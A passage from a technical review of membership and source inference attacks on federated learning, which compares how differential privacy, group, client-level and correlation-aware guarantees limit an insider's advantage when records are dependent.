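| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.3% | 77.7% |
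| STL10, photographs | 90.0% | 81.7% | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| FER2013, facial expressions | 93.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

On the two photograph datasets, the attack was 8 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the clients differed. Mo and colleagues suggest that similar updates from the honest clients make the attack easier. On the other two datasets, the difference was small and its direction varied. This attacker must infer membership from a model that averages all the clients, whereas a server can compare the clients' updates and exploit their differences. This may explain part of the contrast with FedMIA-II.

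The noise had almost no effect on these accuracies. The server added Gaussian noise to the gradients it received, but Mo and colleagues do not state an ε, so the results cannot be tied to any particular privacy guarantee. The accuracies also come from the attack's best round, which a real attacker could not identify without a way to check its guesses.

### Finding out which client held a record

In a source inference attack, the attacker already knows that a record was in the training data and tries to identify which client holds it. If several hospitals train a model together, the attack could reveal where a patient was treated. Hu and colleagues introduced the attack in *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) and predicted that it would work better when clients' data differ.

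Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, tested the prediction with a server that follows the training protocol but analyses what it receives. The server computes the target record's loss on the model each client sends back, then names the client whose model has the lowest loss as the record's source. They prove that this client is the most probable source if all clients are equally likely beforehand. If clients send gradients instead of models, the server first uses them to compute each client's updated model.

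Their federations had ten clients, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They also divided the data using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. The next table compares some of their success rates, from the best round, with a rough estimate for an attacker who ignores the updates. This attacker knows every client's mix of classes and names the client with the most records of the target's class. The estimate assumes that the clients hold similar numbers of records.

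| α | Estimate from the mix of classes alone | CIFAR-10, gradients | Purchase, models after 1 local pass | CIFAR-10, models after 10 local passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, nearly identical clients | 11% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| 1 | 29% | 28.5% | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| 0.1, very different clients | 67% | 58.3% | 67.1% | 62.5% |

The success rates rise steeply as the clients become more different, as Hu and colleagues expected. At α = 1 and 0.1, the rates with gradients or a single local pass are close to what an attacker could achieve by knowing only each client's mix of classes. The attack may therefore mostly detect what kind of records a client holds. Knowing the mix barely helps when clients are nearly identical, so the result there after ten local passes is probably due to each client's model having memorised individual images.

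This distinction affects what noise can achieve. Hu and colleagues added DP-SGD noise with α fixed at 1, chosen to bring the attack close to random guessing:

| Dataset and what clients send | ε per round | Attack success without noise | Attack success with noise | Model accuracy without noise | Model accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradients | 1.8 | 28.5% | 22.1% | 64.5% | 13.7% |
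| Purchase, gradients | 2.1 | 30.6% | 23.2% | 85.9% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, models after 10 passes | 2.8 | 55.8% | 19.5% | 70.1% | 9.9% |
| MNIST, models after 10 passes | 3.2 | 22.1% | 11.8% | 99.2% | 9.9% |

The noise greatly reduced the attack's success after ten passes on CIFAR-10, where memorisation seems to have mattered most, but had a smaller effect when clients sent gradients. In the third row, the global model was no better than guessing among ten classes, but the attack was right almost twice as often as chance. A client's update can reveal that the client has many pictures of ships even when the noise hides each picture and the averaged model is useless. Record-level differential privacy does not aim to hide a client's mix of classes.

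Each value of ε in the table covers a single round. Added over the 20 rounds of training, the values total 36 for the first row and 64 for the last, and at both totals the cap on membership advantage is practically 1. In the published results, then, even noise strong enough to ruin these models left the total guarantee too weak to usefully limit membership advantage.

### Gradient access, differing clients and calibrated noise

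None of the experiments described here tests membership inference by an insider when clients treat different patients and add noise for a stated ε. All three conditions may occur together in a real federation of hospitals.

*FedXDS* (2026) partly matches this setting. Its clients share data features with noise set for a given ε, and its accuracy tests include clients with very different data. But its attacker only queries a model trained on the shared features and does not see gradients. The published privacy test also gives only recall (the true-positive rate), which does not by itself show the attacker's advantage.

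| Study | Attacker sees updates or gradients | Clients' data differ | Noise has a stated ε | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphries and colleagues | No | No federation, but members and non-members differ | Yes | Membership |
| Bertoli | No | Not varied | Yes | Membership and source |
| Bai, Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but only without DP-SGD | No | Membership |
| Mo and colleagues | Yes, to disguise its own updates | Yes | No | Membership |
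| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at one level when there is noise | Yes, per round | Source |
| *FedXDS* | No | In the accuracy tests | Yes | Membership |

Hu and colleagues come closest, but their attacker already knows that the target is a member. Work on shuffled updates has a similar gap. *IntraShuffler* (2026) points out that recent studies of shuffling in federations whose clients choose different levels of privacy have focused more on privacy accounting than on testing actual attacks.

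An experiment that combined the three conditions would also need to draw its non-members from the same population as the target client's records. If they came mostly from other clients, as in the tests by Bai, Liu and colleagues, the result would partly measure how well an attacker could infer membership from the client's mix of classes, without using any update.

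## Whether inference through other people's records is a failure of differential privacy

An attacker who learns from a model which hospital supplied its training data can use that to guess who the members are. Some researchers regard this as a failure of differential privacy, while others reply that differential privacy never promised to prevent it. The argument that it is a failure runs as follows:

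1. A privacy guarantee should limit how much an attacker learns about whether a person's record was used.
2. When records depend on one another, a model can reveal this through other people's records.
3. Differential privacy puts no useful limit on what a model reveals by that route.
4. Differential privacy therefore fails to protect membership.

The disagreement is about the first premise, which concerns what a privacy guarantee should promise, and not about the mathematics. Nobody disputes that the noisy count of infections on a hospital ward had ε = 0.1 and still allowed an advantage of 0.993.

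Humphries and colleagues changed their wording over time. In 2020 they titled their first version *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference*. In the final paper they wrote that their result "does not mean that DP is broken or flawed". They were blunter again in the slides for their July 2023 conference talk, concluding that "Differential Privacy does not protect as expected" and that ordinary attacks "can break the bounds of DP".

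The final paper has the most accurate wording. The caps on advantage are theorems about games with independent records, so an attack in a game with dependent records cannot break them. The phrase "as expected" is fair for readers who assumed the caps covered all data. But the final paper's claim that the guarantees of differential privacy "no longer apply" to dependent data is too strong. The guarantee still holds for every dataset, and only the caps derived from it are lost when records are dependent.

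### The causal reply

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that differential privacy limits the effect of a person's data on the output, but not everything others can infer about that person from the output. A record with almost no effect on an output can still be strongly correlated with it.

In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose for simplicity that Byron has the disease exactly when Ada does, and that the survey publishes the number of cases with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The connection between Ada's record and the published number then depends on what one means by a change in her record:

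- **Observing it.** Someone who learns that Ada's record is positive also learns that Byron's is. The true count is 2 higher than if both were negative, so the probability of an output can differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4.
- **Intervening on it.** Someone who changes Ada's entry in the database from negative to positive leaves Byron's entry alone. The count rises by 1, and the factor is at most e, or about 2.7.

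Tschantz and colleagues write do(Dᵢ = d) for an intervention that sets person i's entry to d. They prove that a method is ε-differentially private exactly when

Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

for every person i, every output o, every two values d and d′, and every distribution of the data. The records need not be independent. If one replaces the interventions with ordinary observations, the condition becomes stricter, and differential privacy then guarantees it only when the records are independent or the attacker already knows all the others. This explains how some researchers could insist that differential privacy assumes independence while others denied it.

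The causal reading dates from the 2006 paper in which Dwork introduced the term "differential privacy". Tschantz and colleagues quote Dwork's statement that a harmful disclosure may still happen, but "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it". Kasiviswanathan and Smith later expressed the idea in terms of an attacker's beliefs, comparing what the attacker believes after seeing the output with what the same attacker would have believed had one person withheld their data. Differential privacy keeps these two beliefs close, whatever the attacker knew beforehand, but the attacker's belief may still move far from what it was before the output appeared.

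### Removing one patient and retraining

A thought experiment separates the two kinds of inference. Suppose an attack labels a patient as a member. The hospital trains the model many times with the patient's record and many times without it, and the attacker repeats the attack on each model. The hospital then compares how often the attack labels the patient as a member in each case. Many runs are needed because noise alone can change the result of a single run.

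The two training sets are neighbours, so these frequencies cannot differ by more than the third cap, wherever the data came from. If they hardly differ, the attack has not detected the patient's record, but it may have detected the hospital.

This happens on the infected ward of 100 patients, where the attacker labels the target a member if the noisy count is above 50. The attack labels the target a member 99.66% of the time with the target's record included, and 99.63% of the time without it, when the true count is 99. Removing the record changes the label in about one release in 2,800, so the attack would almost always still label the patient a member after the hospital had deleted the record.

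It follows that this attack has no advantage when the non-members come from the same ward. The same is true of the attacker in the mixture game who identifies the owner's hospital correctly 90% of the time:

| Non-members from the training hospital | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

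In the last row, the cap also applies to every other attack, because members and non-members are independent draws from one population, as in Game 1.

Whether this answer is sufficient depends on what share of its patients the hospital used. Suppose an attacker knows that the target attends hospital A, thinks hospitals A and B equally likely to have trained the model, and then learns that it was A. If A trained on a random tenth of its patients, the probability that the target is a member rises from 5% to 10%. If A trained on all of them, it rises from 50% to 100%. In the second case, A has no non-members to compare the target with, so identifying the hospital is enough to establish membership. As the thought experiment shows, the target's own record contributed almost nothing, but the attacker's conclusion is still true.

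### Attacks that succeed without the model

Some attacks score well for a less interesting reason, which is that the members and non-members in the test are visibly different. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets that researchers had used to test attacks on language and image models. For each one they built a "blind" classifier, which looks only at the record and never queries a model. The blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight. These are four of the results:

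| Dataset | How members and non-members differ | False-positive rate | Members found, best published attack | Members found, blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 and after 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv, all months | Papers from before March 2023 and from that month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
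| LAION-MI | English image captions and captions translated into English | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The classifiers were simple. The one for arXiv papers from all months labelled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. On WikiMIA, extracting the dates mentioned in each text was enough to find 52.3% of members, and a classifier based on word counts did better. LAION-MI's captions were deliberately selected to be hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still revealed many members.

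Das and colleagues conclude that such tests show nothing about what the models leak. The published attacks may have extracted some real information from the models, but the tests cannot separate it from the differences between member and non-member texts. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports the same problem in most tests of models that combine text with other media. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that most attacks on language models score close to chance when members and non-members come from the same distribution. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes an earlier study of the Pythia language models in which attacks also scored near chance and the results changed with the choice of non-members.

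*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such differences. It defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a record in the training set, which is what the remove-and-retrain experiment measures. When retraining is impossible, it estimates this effect by giving more weight to non-members that resemble members. Each non-member receives the weight π/(1 − π), where π is the probability that a record like it is a member. A non-member with π = 0.8 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one with π = 0.2. The correction cannot help if no non-members resemble the members.

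One test of the correction used a small language model fine-tuned on titles of press statements from the Biden White House. A loss-based attack had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration. The correction lowered the AUC to about 0.6, close to the result when the non-members were unused Biden titles.

Even and colleagues also attacked a linear model trained with DP-SGD on artificial data, at ε = 0.602 and δ = 0.01. The largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.02 when the non-members came from the members' distribution and 0.18 when they came from a different one. Both gaps are below the third cap, which is 0.30 at these settings. But with the shifted non-members, the true-positive rate at some false-positive rates exceeded the separate limit that differential privacy sets on it. Weighting by the true probabilities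 reduced the gap to 0.03 and removed the apparent violation. With estimated probabilities, which a real evaluator would have to use, the gap averaged 0.06 but varied widely.

Shifted non-members do not explain the attack in the mixture game, where a blind classifier has an advantage of 0. There the model does leak something, namely the hospital its data came from. The table compares this case with two others:

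| Non-members come from | Best advantage without the model | Best advantage with the model | Largest effect of removing the target's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A population that the attacker knows to be different | Up to 1 | Up to 1 | The cap |
| The other hospital, in the mixture game | 0 | Close to 1 | The cap |
| The training hospital | 0 | The cap | The cap |

The causal reply is therefore right that differential privacy limits the record's own effect in every case. But it would be wrong to dismiss the mixture game as another badly designed test.

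### When a close copy was in the training data

The remove-and-retrain experiment assumes agreement on what it means for a record to be in the training data. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (September 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues examined what happens when the training data contains a slightly different copy of the record. They compared training sets containing only the exact record, only near copies of it, both, or neither. Such copies are common in online news because many sites publish the same story with small edits.

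In one test of LiRA, the attack that compares a model with reference models trained with and without the target, Liu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 128 copies of a language model on news articles. They set LiRA's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of absent articles when the training data contained no near copy either. When a near copy was present, LiRA flagged 99.7% of absent articles. Without near copies, a "member" verdict was about 62 times as likely for a present article as for an absent one. With near copies, it was about equally likely for both, so it was no longer evidence that the model had trained on that exact article.

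Filtering out the closest copies and retraining did not solve the problem. A simpler loss-based attack, with its threshold set for 5% false positives, still flagged at least 92% of absent articles whose less similar copies had survived the filter. It flagged only 10% of absent articles when the copies were paraphrases that shared few words with the original.

Whether the exact record leaves a trace of its own depends on the type of model. For image classifiers, Liu, Liu and colleagues added eight altered copies of each target picture to the training data. For the most vulnerable pictures, the attack's ability to detect the exact picture fell from 0.55 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, because the copies had largely taken its place. Language models kept a trace of the exact wording. On a set of Wikipedia articles, an auditor who knew that near copies were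 present could still tell almost perfectly whether the exact passage was there too.

The result for images shows that removing records one at a time can miss their combined effect. If several near copies have the same effect on a model, removing any one of them changes little, but removing them all may completely change the conclusion.

The right definition of "member" also depends on whose information the copy contains. Suppose a patient moves between two hospitals and each keeps a slightly different version of her file. If only one version was in the training data, an attack that flags the other is wrong about the exact record but right that the model trained on her information. Choosing the person as the unit of privacy resolves this case, because the guarantee then covers both files. It does not resolve the case of the two sisters with a hereditary disease. Their files may be just as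 similar, but a per-person guarantee treats them separately because they belong to different people. An attack that flags one sister because the other's file was in the training data is wrong about membership but may still reveal the flagged sister's disease.

### The patient's harm and the hospital's decision

With the causal reading, a hospital can answer a patient who asks, before agreeing to take part, whether adding her record will make things worse for her. At ε = 0.1, it can truthfully say that leaving the record out would change the probability of any result by at most about 10%. It still cannot promise that nobody will be able to tell from the model whether her record was used.

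The patient may care more about whether an insurer can learn her diagnosis than about whether her own record revealed it. If the insurer works out that a model was trained on all of a hospital's HIV patients, and knows that she is treated there, it learns her diagnosis. Her premium rises by the same amount whether the insurer inferred this from her record or from the other 999.

Defenders of the causal reading can compare her to the smoker whose premium rises after a study links smoking to cancer. Few people would call that study a breach of his privacy. But the study was meant to find something about smokers in general, and it did. The HIV model reveals which hospital's patients it was trained on, which nobody needs to know to choose a drug dose. The two cases are not always so easy to distinguish, since a model for one hospital's patients has to learn what those patients are like.

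Tschantz and colleagues accept that the causal guarantee does not prevent this harm. Someone who fears such inferences gains little by refusing to take part and would, they write, "have to lobby others to not participate". They think the causal view suits one person's decision, while the view based on correlation suits the participants as a group. Researchers disagree about whether protecting the group counts as privacy. McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, has suggested that people may be entitled to privacy only for the data they provide, and not for everything that others can infer about them.

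Removing a person's record does not undo all the effects of their presence. Kifer and Machanavajjhala imagine that Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, who then become friends. Deleting Bob's account leaves their friendship in the data. Similarly, a patient who brought an infection to a ward of 100 may have changed everyone else's records. Deleting that patient's row would still leave the other 99 infections in the count. Tschantz and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing a person's entry in the database from the facts about the person. Changing only Ada's entry has an effect of at most ε, but changing her genes also changes Byron's genes, and therefore his entry, so the total effect can be 2ε.

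The causal reply is weakest in a federation of hospitals, where one client may hold all the related records. The hospital often decides for all its patients at once whether to join, so the relevant experiment is to remove all their records. If the infected ward is one client's whole dataset, the attack's verdicts change as follows:

| Infected patients removed | Probability that the attack answers "member" |
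|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 99.1% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

The effect is far below the cap of 0.05 for a single patient, but it is 0.993 for the hospital, and a per-record guarantee of ε = 0.1 barely limits the hospital-level effect. The hospital's decision to take part causes this effect, so it can't be dismissed as mere correlation.

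## Guarantees for groups, clients and correlated data

A guarantee for single records does not stop an insider who infers membership through other people's records. A data owner can either protect a larger unit that contains all the related records, or model how the records depend on one another and add noise to match. Protecting a larger unit requires less knowledge of the data, but it can take so much noise that the model becomes useless.

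### Related records under Gaussian noise

Suppose the records of m patients depend on one another but on nobody else's. If one record can shift everything the attacker sees by μ standard deviations of the noise, all m together can shift it by at most mμ. The attacker may not know what the related records contain. But for any given set of unrelated records, the possible training sets with and without the target differ in at most m records. The best attacker's advantage is therefore at most

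2Φ(mμ/2) − 1.

For μ = 0.2, this gives:

| Related records | Combined shift | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 10 | Almost 1 |

Related records weaken the guarantee faster than extra rounds do, because the shift grows in proportion to the number of related records, m, but only with the square root of the number of rounds. Ten relatives therefore increase the shift as much as 100 rounds do. To keep the advantage for all ten at 0.08, the hospitals would need to add ten times as much noise.

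The same calculation with ε and δ gives a much weaker limit. The group's ε is mε, and its δ grows even faster, by a factor of (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) (Liu and Li, 2026, *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*). If ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one record, ten records have ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.13, which guarantees almost nothing. Gaussian noise that just meets the single-record guarantee has μ ≈ 0.27. It limits the advantage to 0.31 for three related records and 0.82 for ten. For three records, the third cap allows 0.91.

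The formula limits what training reveals, but not what an attacker can infer from a relative's record they already have. The owner must also know m, the number of correlated records. If all 1,000 patients of a hospital share something that the attacker does not know, m is 1,000, and even μ = 0.01 allows the attacker an advantage of almost 1.

### Clipping a client's whole update

Client-level differential privacy removes the need to count related records by making a client's whole dataset the unit of protection. The client trains on its records, then clips its update to a norm of at most C before noise is added. Adding or removing the client therefore shifts the sum of the updates by at most C, however closely related its records are.

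Suppose the infected ward of 100 patients is one client, and the noise limits the effect of replacing its whole dataset to μ = 0.2. The attacker's advantage is then at most 0.08, even though all the patients share the same infection status. But the model can then learn almost nothing about whether the ward was infected.

The next table shows the noise this requires in one round for a model with a million parameters. The clients have equal weight, C is 1, and adding or removing a client gives μ = 0.2, so the standard deviation of the noise in the average must be five times one client's maximum contribution.

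| | 4 hospitals | 5,000 phones | 1,000,000 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client's share of the average | 1/4 | 1/5,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in each parameter | 1.25 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| Typical length of the noise across all parameters | 1,250 | 1 | 0.005 |

The averaged update has length at most 1. With a million phones, the noise barely changes it, while with four hospitals, the noise is over a thousand times longer than the update. With 5,000 phones, the noise and the update are about equally long. Training can still succeed because the noise partly cancels over many rounds, while the useful part of the updates does not. Hospitals also take part in many more rounds than phones, and 100 rounds at this noise level give a total μ of 2.

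With only four hospitals, no algorithm can give each one this much protection and still learn much from their data. If each hospital can shift the result of the whole run by at most 0.2 standard deviations, the group formula limits the shift from all four together to 0.8. Someone who saw the result would then have an advantage of at most 0.31 in distinguishing a model trained on all four hospitals from one trained on no data, so the model can have learned very little. For a million phones, the same formula gives a limit of 200,000 standard deviations, which leaves plenty of room to learn.

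Record-level guarantees also need less noise for the same privacy parameters because random sampling of records within a client strengthens them, as *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* notes. This sampling does not strengthen a client-level guarantee, which protects the whole update regardless of which records the client used.

### People whose records lie with several clients

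A person often does not correspond to a single record or a single client. For example, a patient may have several records at each of two hospitals, and an attacker interested in her may have none of them. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such an attacker could still tell that the federation had used a person's data.

One experiment used images of handwritten letters and digits by 3,500 people. Half of the writers were members, and their images were spread across 16 clients. Each writer had about 140 images, and the clients trained on half of each member's images. The attacker had other images by the same writers and checked whether the model's loss on any of them fell below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker needed to know whether a few other writers were members, and as few as five were enough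 for a fairly successful attack.

The table shows the results without noise and with three units of privacy, each at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The advantage can be calculated from the accuracy because there were about as many members as non-members.

| Unit of privacy | Attack accuracy | Advantage | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 82% | 0.64 | 91.9% |
| One image | 73% | 0.46 | 85.1% |
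| One writer | 65% | 0.30 | 81.5% |
| One client | 51% | 0.02 | 41.0% |

Protecting single images helped only a little. Each writer contributed about 70 training images, so the guarantee for all of them together has an ε of about 280. Protecting whole clients stopped the attack but reduced accuracy by 51 percentage points, as expected with only 16 clients. Protecting writers was a better compromise, although the attacker's remaining advantage of 0.30 is substantial. Lowering ε to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 68.9% with image-level protection and 57.4% with writer-level protection. Newer results from the NIST genomics event, where noise at ε = 10 ruined the model, also suggest that small federations lose much accuracy with such guarantees.

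The attack's success depends on how distinctive a person's records are. When Suri, Kanani and colleagues treated each character in Shakespeare's plays as a person and trained a model to predict the next letter, the attack did no better than guessing. The characters use letters similarly, so the model's loss did not show which characters were in its training data.

To achieve writer-level protection, each client averaged a writer's gradients within a batch and clipped the average, so that a writer with many images had no more influence than one with few. A person with records at several clients can still affect the result through each of them. Liu and Li therefore call two federations' datasets neighbouring if they differ only in one person's records, wherever those records are. Under this definition, the person's ε and δ add up across hospitals, as they do across rounds.

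Gaussian noise again allows a more exact calculation. Suppose a patient has a record at two hospitals, and each record alone gives μ = 0.2. If each hospital adds the full noise to its own update, the two shifts combine as they would over two rounds, giving a total μ of 0.28 and an advantage of 0.11. If the hospitals instead add shares of a single planned amount of noise and the attacker sees only the sum of the updates, both shifts may point in the same direction, which would raise the total μ to 0.4 and the advantage to 0.16.

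Liu and Li calculated how many hospitals an attacker must combine to pick out one person among n. In their model, each hospital publishes one noisy bit, produced like the survey respondent's answer. The number of hospitals needed grows in proportion to (log n)/ε². For 10,000 patients and ε = 1, the number is between about 80 and 170 by their bounds, so four hospitals would not be enough. But an attacker who is targeting a particular patient needs much less information. If the same true bit lies behind all four answers, the attacker's advantage at guessing it is 0.64, compared with 0.46 from one answer.

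### Dependence between clients

Clipping limits what a client's own update reveals about it, but other clients' updates may also reveal information about that client. If three hospitals in a region report many cases of an infection, the fourth probably has many as well. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) uses the term "lateral floor" for the information that all the other clients' data hold about one client's share of sensitive cases. Adding more noise to that client's update cannot reduce this information. If all four hospitals' data depend on one another, the group formula applies to them as it does to relatives, and a client-level μ of 0.2 allows an advantage of up to 0.31.

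Two clients' outputs can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. In an example from Liu and Li, one hospital holds a random bit. Another holds the same bit if a patient lacks a certain condition and the opposite bit if she has it. Each hospital publishes its bit with noise at ε = 1. An attacker learns nothing about the condition from either published bit alone, but has an advantage of 0.21 after checking whether the two match. The example is artificial, but neither hospital could find this leak by auditing only its own output.

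*Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two records that have opposite values 98% of the time. Seeing one noisy record changes the log-odds between its two possible values by 0.944, which is within the limit of ε = 1. Seeing both can change the log-odds by 1.846. An attacker who combines the records can therefore exceed the single-record limit, even though noise was added to each record separately.

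### Definitions that model dependence

Several privacy definitions include assumptions about how the records were generated. The last column of the table gives the scale of Laplace noise that each one requires for the published count at ε = 0.1, in the ward where all 100 patients are infected or none is, with equal probability. Ordinary differential privacy requires a scale of 10.

| Definition | What it limits to a factor of e^ε | What the owner must know | Noise scale |
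|---|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | The change in an output's probability between two chosen secrets, for every distribution in a chosen class | Which distributions an attacker might believe in | 1,000 |
| Dependent differential privacy | The change in an output's probability when one record changes and related records change with it | How many records are related, and how strongly | 1,000 |
| Bayesian differential privacy | The change in an output's probability when the target changes, whichever other records the attacker knows | The joint distribution of the records, or limits on it | 1,000 |
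| Pointwise maximal leakage | The rise in the probability of any value of a record after an output appears | The joint distribution, including how common each value is | 474 |

All four definitions require far more noise than differential privacy in this case because the patients' data are completely dependent. The differences between them are more useful when the dependence is weaker.

#### Pufferfish

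*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) gave the first method that works for any choice of secrets and distributions. For every pair of secrets, such as "Alice has flu" and "Alice does not have flu", the method compares the distributions of the true answer under each secret. It finds the least distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and scales the noise to the largest such distance across all pairs. To protect membership, the secrets would be "the patient's record was in the training data" and "it was not".

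In an example from Song and colleagues, four people meet regularly, and the number with flu is usually two. Learning that Alice has flu makes higher counts more likely, but no part of the distribution has to move by more than 2. The noise scale is therefore 2/ε, compared with 4/ε for a guarantee that covers all four people as a group. Song and colleagues prove that their method never needs more noise than group privacy.

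The reduction in noise can be much larger. On the wards where 60% or 40% of 100 patients are infected, the distance is 12, so the noise scale is 12/ε instead of 100/ε. At ε = 1, the published count would still give some indication of which ward it came from. The calculation assumes that the owner has correctly described the two wards and the attacker's beliefs about them.

Finding these distances usually takes too much computation to be practical, according to *Attribute Privacy* (2020). Song and colleagues therefore developed a faster method for records whose dependence follows a known network. It adds noise for the records close to the target, with a correction for the small influence of distant ones. In their example of a sequence of 100 records, where each depends directly only on the one before, the method needs a noise scale of 13 at ε = 1, while group privacy needs 100.

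They also tested the method on about a million readings of one household's electricity use, publishing the share of time spent at each of 51 levels. At ε = 1, the total error was 0.02 with their method and 103 with group privacy, although the shares add up to only 1. They estimated the dependence between readings from the household's own data and protected only against an attacker whose beliefs match that estimate. An attacker with other beliefs may learn more. If the attacker's probabilities, given each secret, differ by a factor of at most e^Δ from the nearest description in the class the method protects against, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2Δ. For example, with a factor of 1.5, ε rises from 1 to 1.8.

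Pufferfish guarantees also cannot always be combined across repeated rounds by adding their ε values. The faster method allows this if the same records are treated as close to the target in every release.

#### Dependent and Bayesian differential privacy

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal proposed dependent differential privacy along with their attack on location data. Their method gives each pair of records a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how much one changes with the other, and sets the noise by the sum of the resulting changes. In their example of two numbers, where the second changes half as much as the first, the noise scale for the sum is 1.5/ε, compared with 2/ε under group privacy. Song and colleagues object that the method does not explain how to calculate the coefficients for a whole class of distributions.

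Bayesian differential privacy averages over the records that the attacker does not know. The guarantee must hold whether the attacker knows all of the other records, some of them or none. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020) points out that an attacker who knows less may be more dangerous, as in the example of the infected ward. *Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that an owner can add up ε over several releases under this definition, which is not true of Pufferfish in general.

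Lange, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Correlated Data*, show that an ε-differentially private method also satisfies the Bayesian definition with parameter mε if at most m records depend on one another. They improve on this for records that follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlations of at most ρ. For sums with clipped values and Laplace noise, the factor m falls to

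1 + m²/(4(1/ρ − m + 2)),

provided that ρ(m − 2) is below 1. In a historical dataset of family heights, with groups of three and correlations of up to 0.275, this factor is 1.85. The owner therefore needs 1.85 times the usual noise, instead of three times. For groups of ten, the formula improves on m only if no correlation exceeds about 0.09.

#### Pointwise maximal leakage

The leakage measure of Saeidian and colleagues also limits how much an attacker can improve at guessing any feature of the record. It adds up at most linearly over several releases, so an owner can track it through many rounds.

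On the infected ward, a leakage limit of 0.1 requires a noise scale of 474, about half of what the other definitions need. Part of this reduction comes from a weaker guarantee, since the attacker's advantage in the mixture game is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The same numerical limit can also give very different protection under different definitions. The leakage about a record can never exceed the leakage from publishing it outright, which is ln 2, or 0.69, for a value that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A leakage limit of 1 would therefore allow the hospital to publish the patient's infection status without noise.

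### What no definition can achieve

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem rules out protecting against every possible dependence in the data while keeping the results useful, and Lange and colleagues calculate the loss of accuracy. If a method satisfies the Bayesian definition for all distributions, and its error stays below α with a probability of more than e^ε/(e^ε + 1), then α must be more than half the range of possible answers. At ε = 1, a hospital that wants its published count of infections among 100 patients to be within the margin of error at least 74% of the time must accept a margin of more than 50, so a published count of 50 could mean anything from no infections to 100.

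Knowing that correlations are small does not by itself improve the guarantee. Lange and colleagues construct two records whose correlation can be arbitrarily close to zero while the leakage is arbitrarily close to 2ε. In one version, the first record is positive in about 1 case in 10,000. The second is positive in 1% of all cases, but in 99% of those where the first is positive. The correlation is 0.10, yet an output of a noisy count of positives at ε = 1 can be 7.2 times as likely when the first record is positive as when it is negative. With independent records, the limit would be 2.7. Rare hereditary diseases could produce this pattern.

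Lange and colleagues prove a leakage bound of ε + 4 ln γ for a more specific model, in which each record in a sequence depends directly on the previous one. Here γ is the largest transition probability divided by the smallest. The bound does not grow with the length of the sequence, but adding noise reduces only ε. In data from an activity monitor, γ was 7.54, so the bound cannot fall below about 8.1 however much noise the owner adds. The true leakage may be lower, but this method cannot prove it.

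These methods mostly publish counts, sums and histograms, and they do not readily extend to a neural network trained over hundreds of rounds. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) adds that most of this research assumes a trusted central party and δ = 0, and does not apply to clients that add their own noise with a positive δ. An owner can always use the group formula for DP-SGD, but its limit is useful only for small groups.

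When nobody can describe the dependence, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring it with an attack. They train a neural network to infer records from the combined noisy outputs, then adjust the noise until the leakage rarely exceeds a chosen limit. In a test on text, this reduced measured leakage from about 0.33 to 0.12. Like any audit, the method doesn't guarantee protection against a better attacker.

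### What a deployment would have to state

Patients cannot determine from ε alone how much an insider could learn. A federation would also have to state the assumptions behind it. The table starts with a published μ of 0.2, which limits the advantage to 0.08 if all the example statements are true. The last column gives the limit when one of them is false.

| What to state | Example statement | What might be true instead | Highest advantage |
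|---|---|---|---|
| The unit of privacy | The guarantee protects one record | A patient has three records | 0.24 |
| The definition of neighbouring datasets | They differ by one added or removed record | The attacker wants to know which of two records the hospital used | 0.16 |
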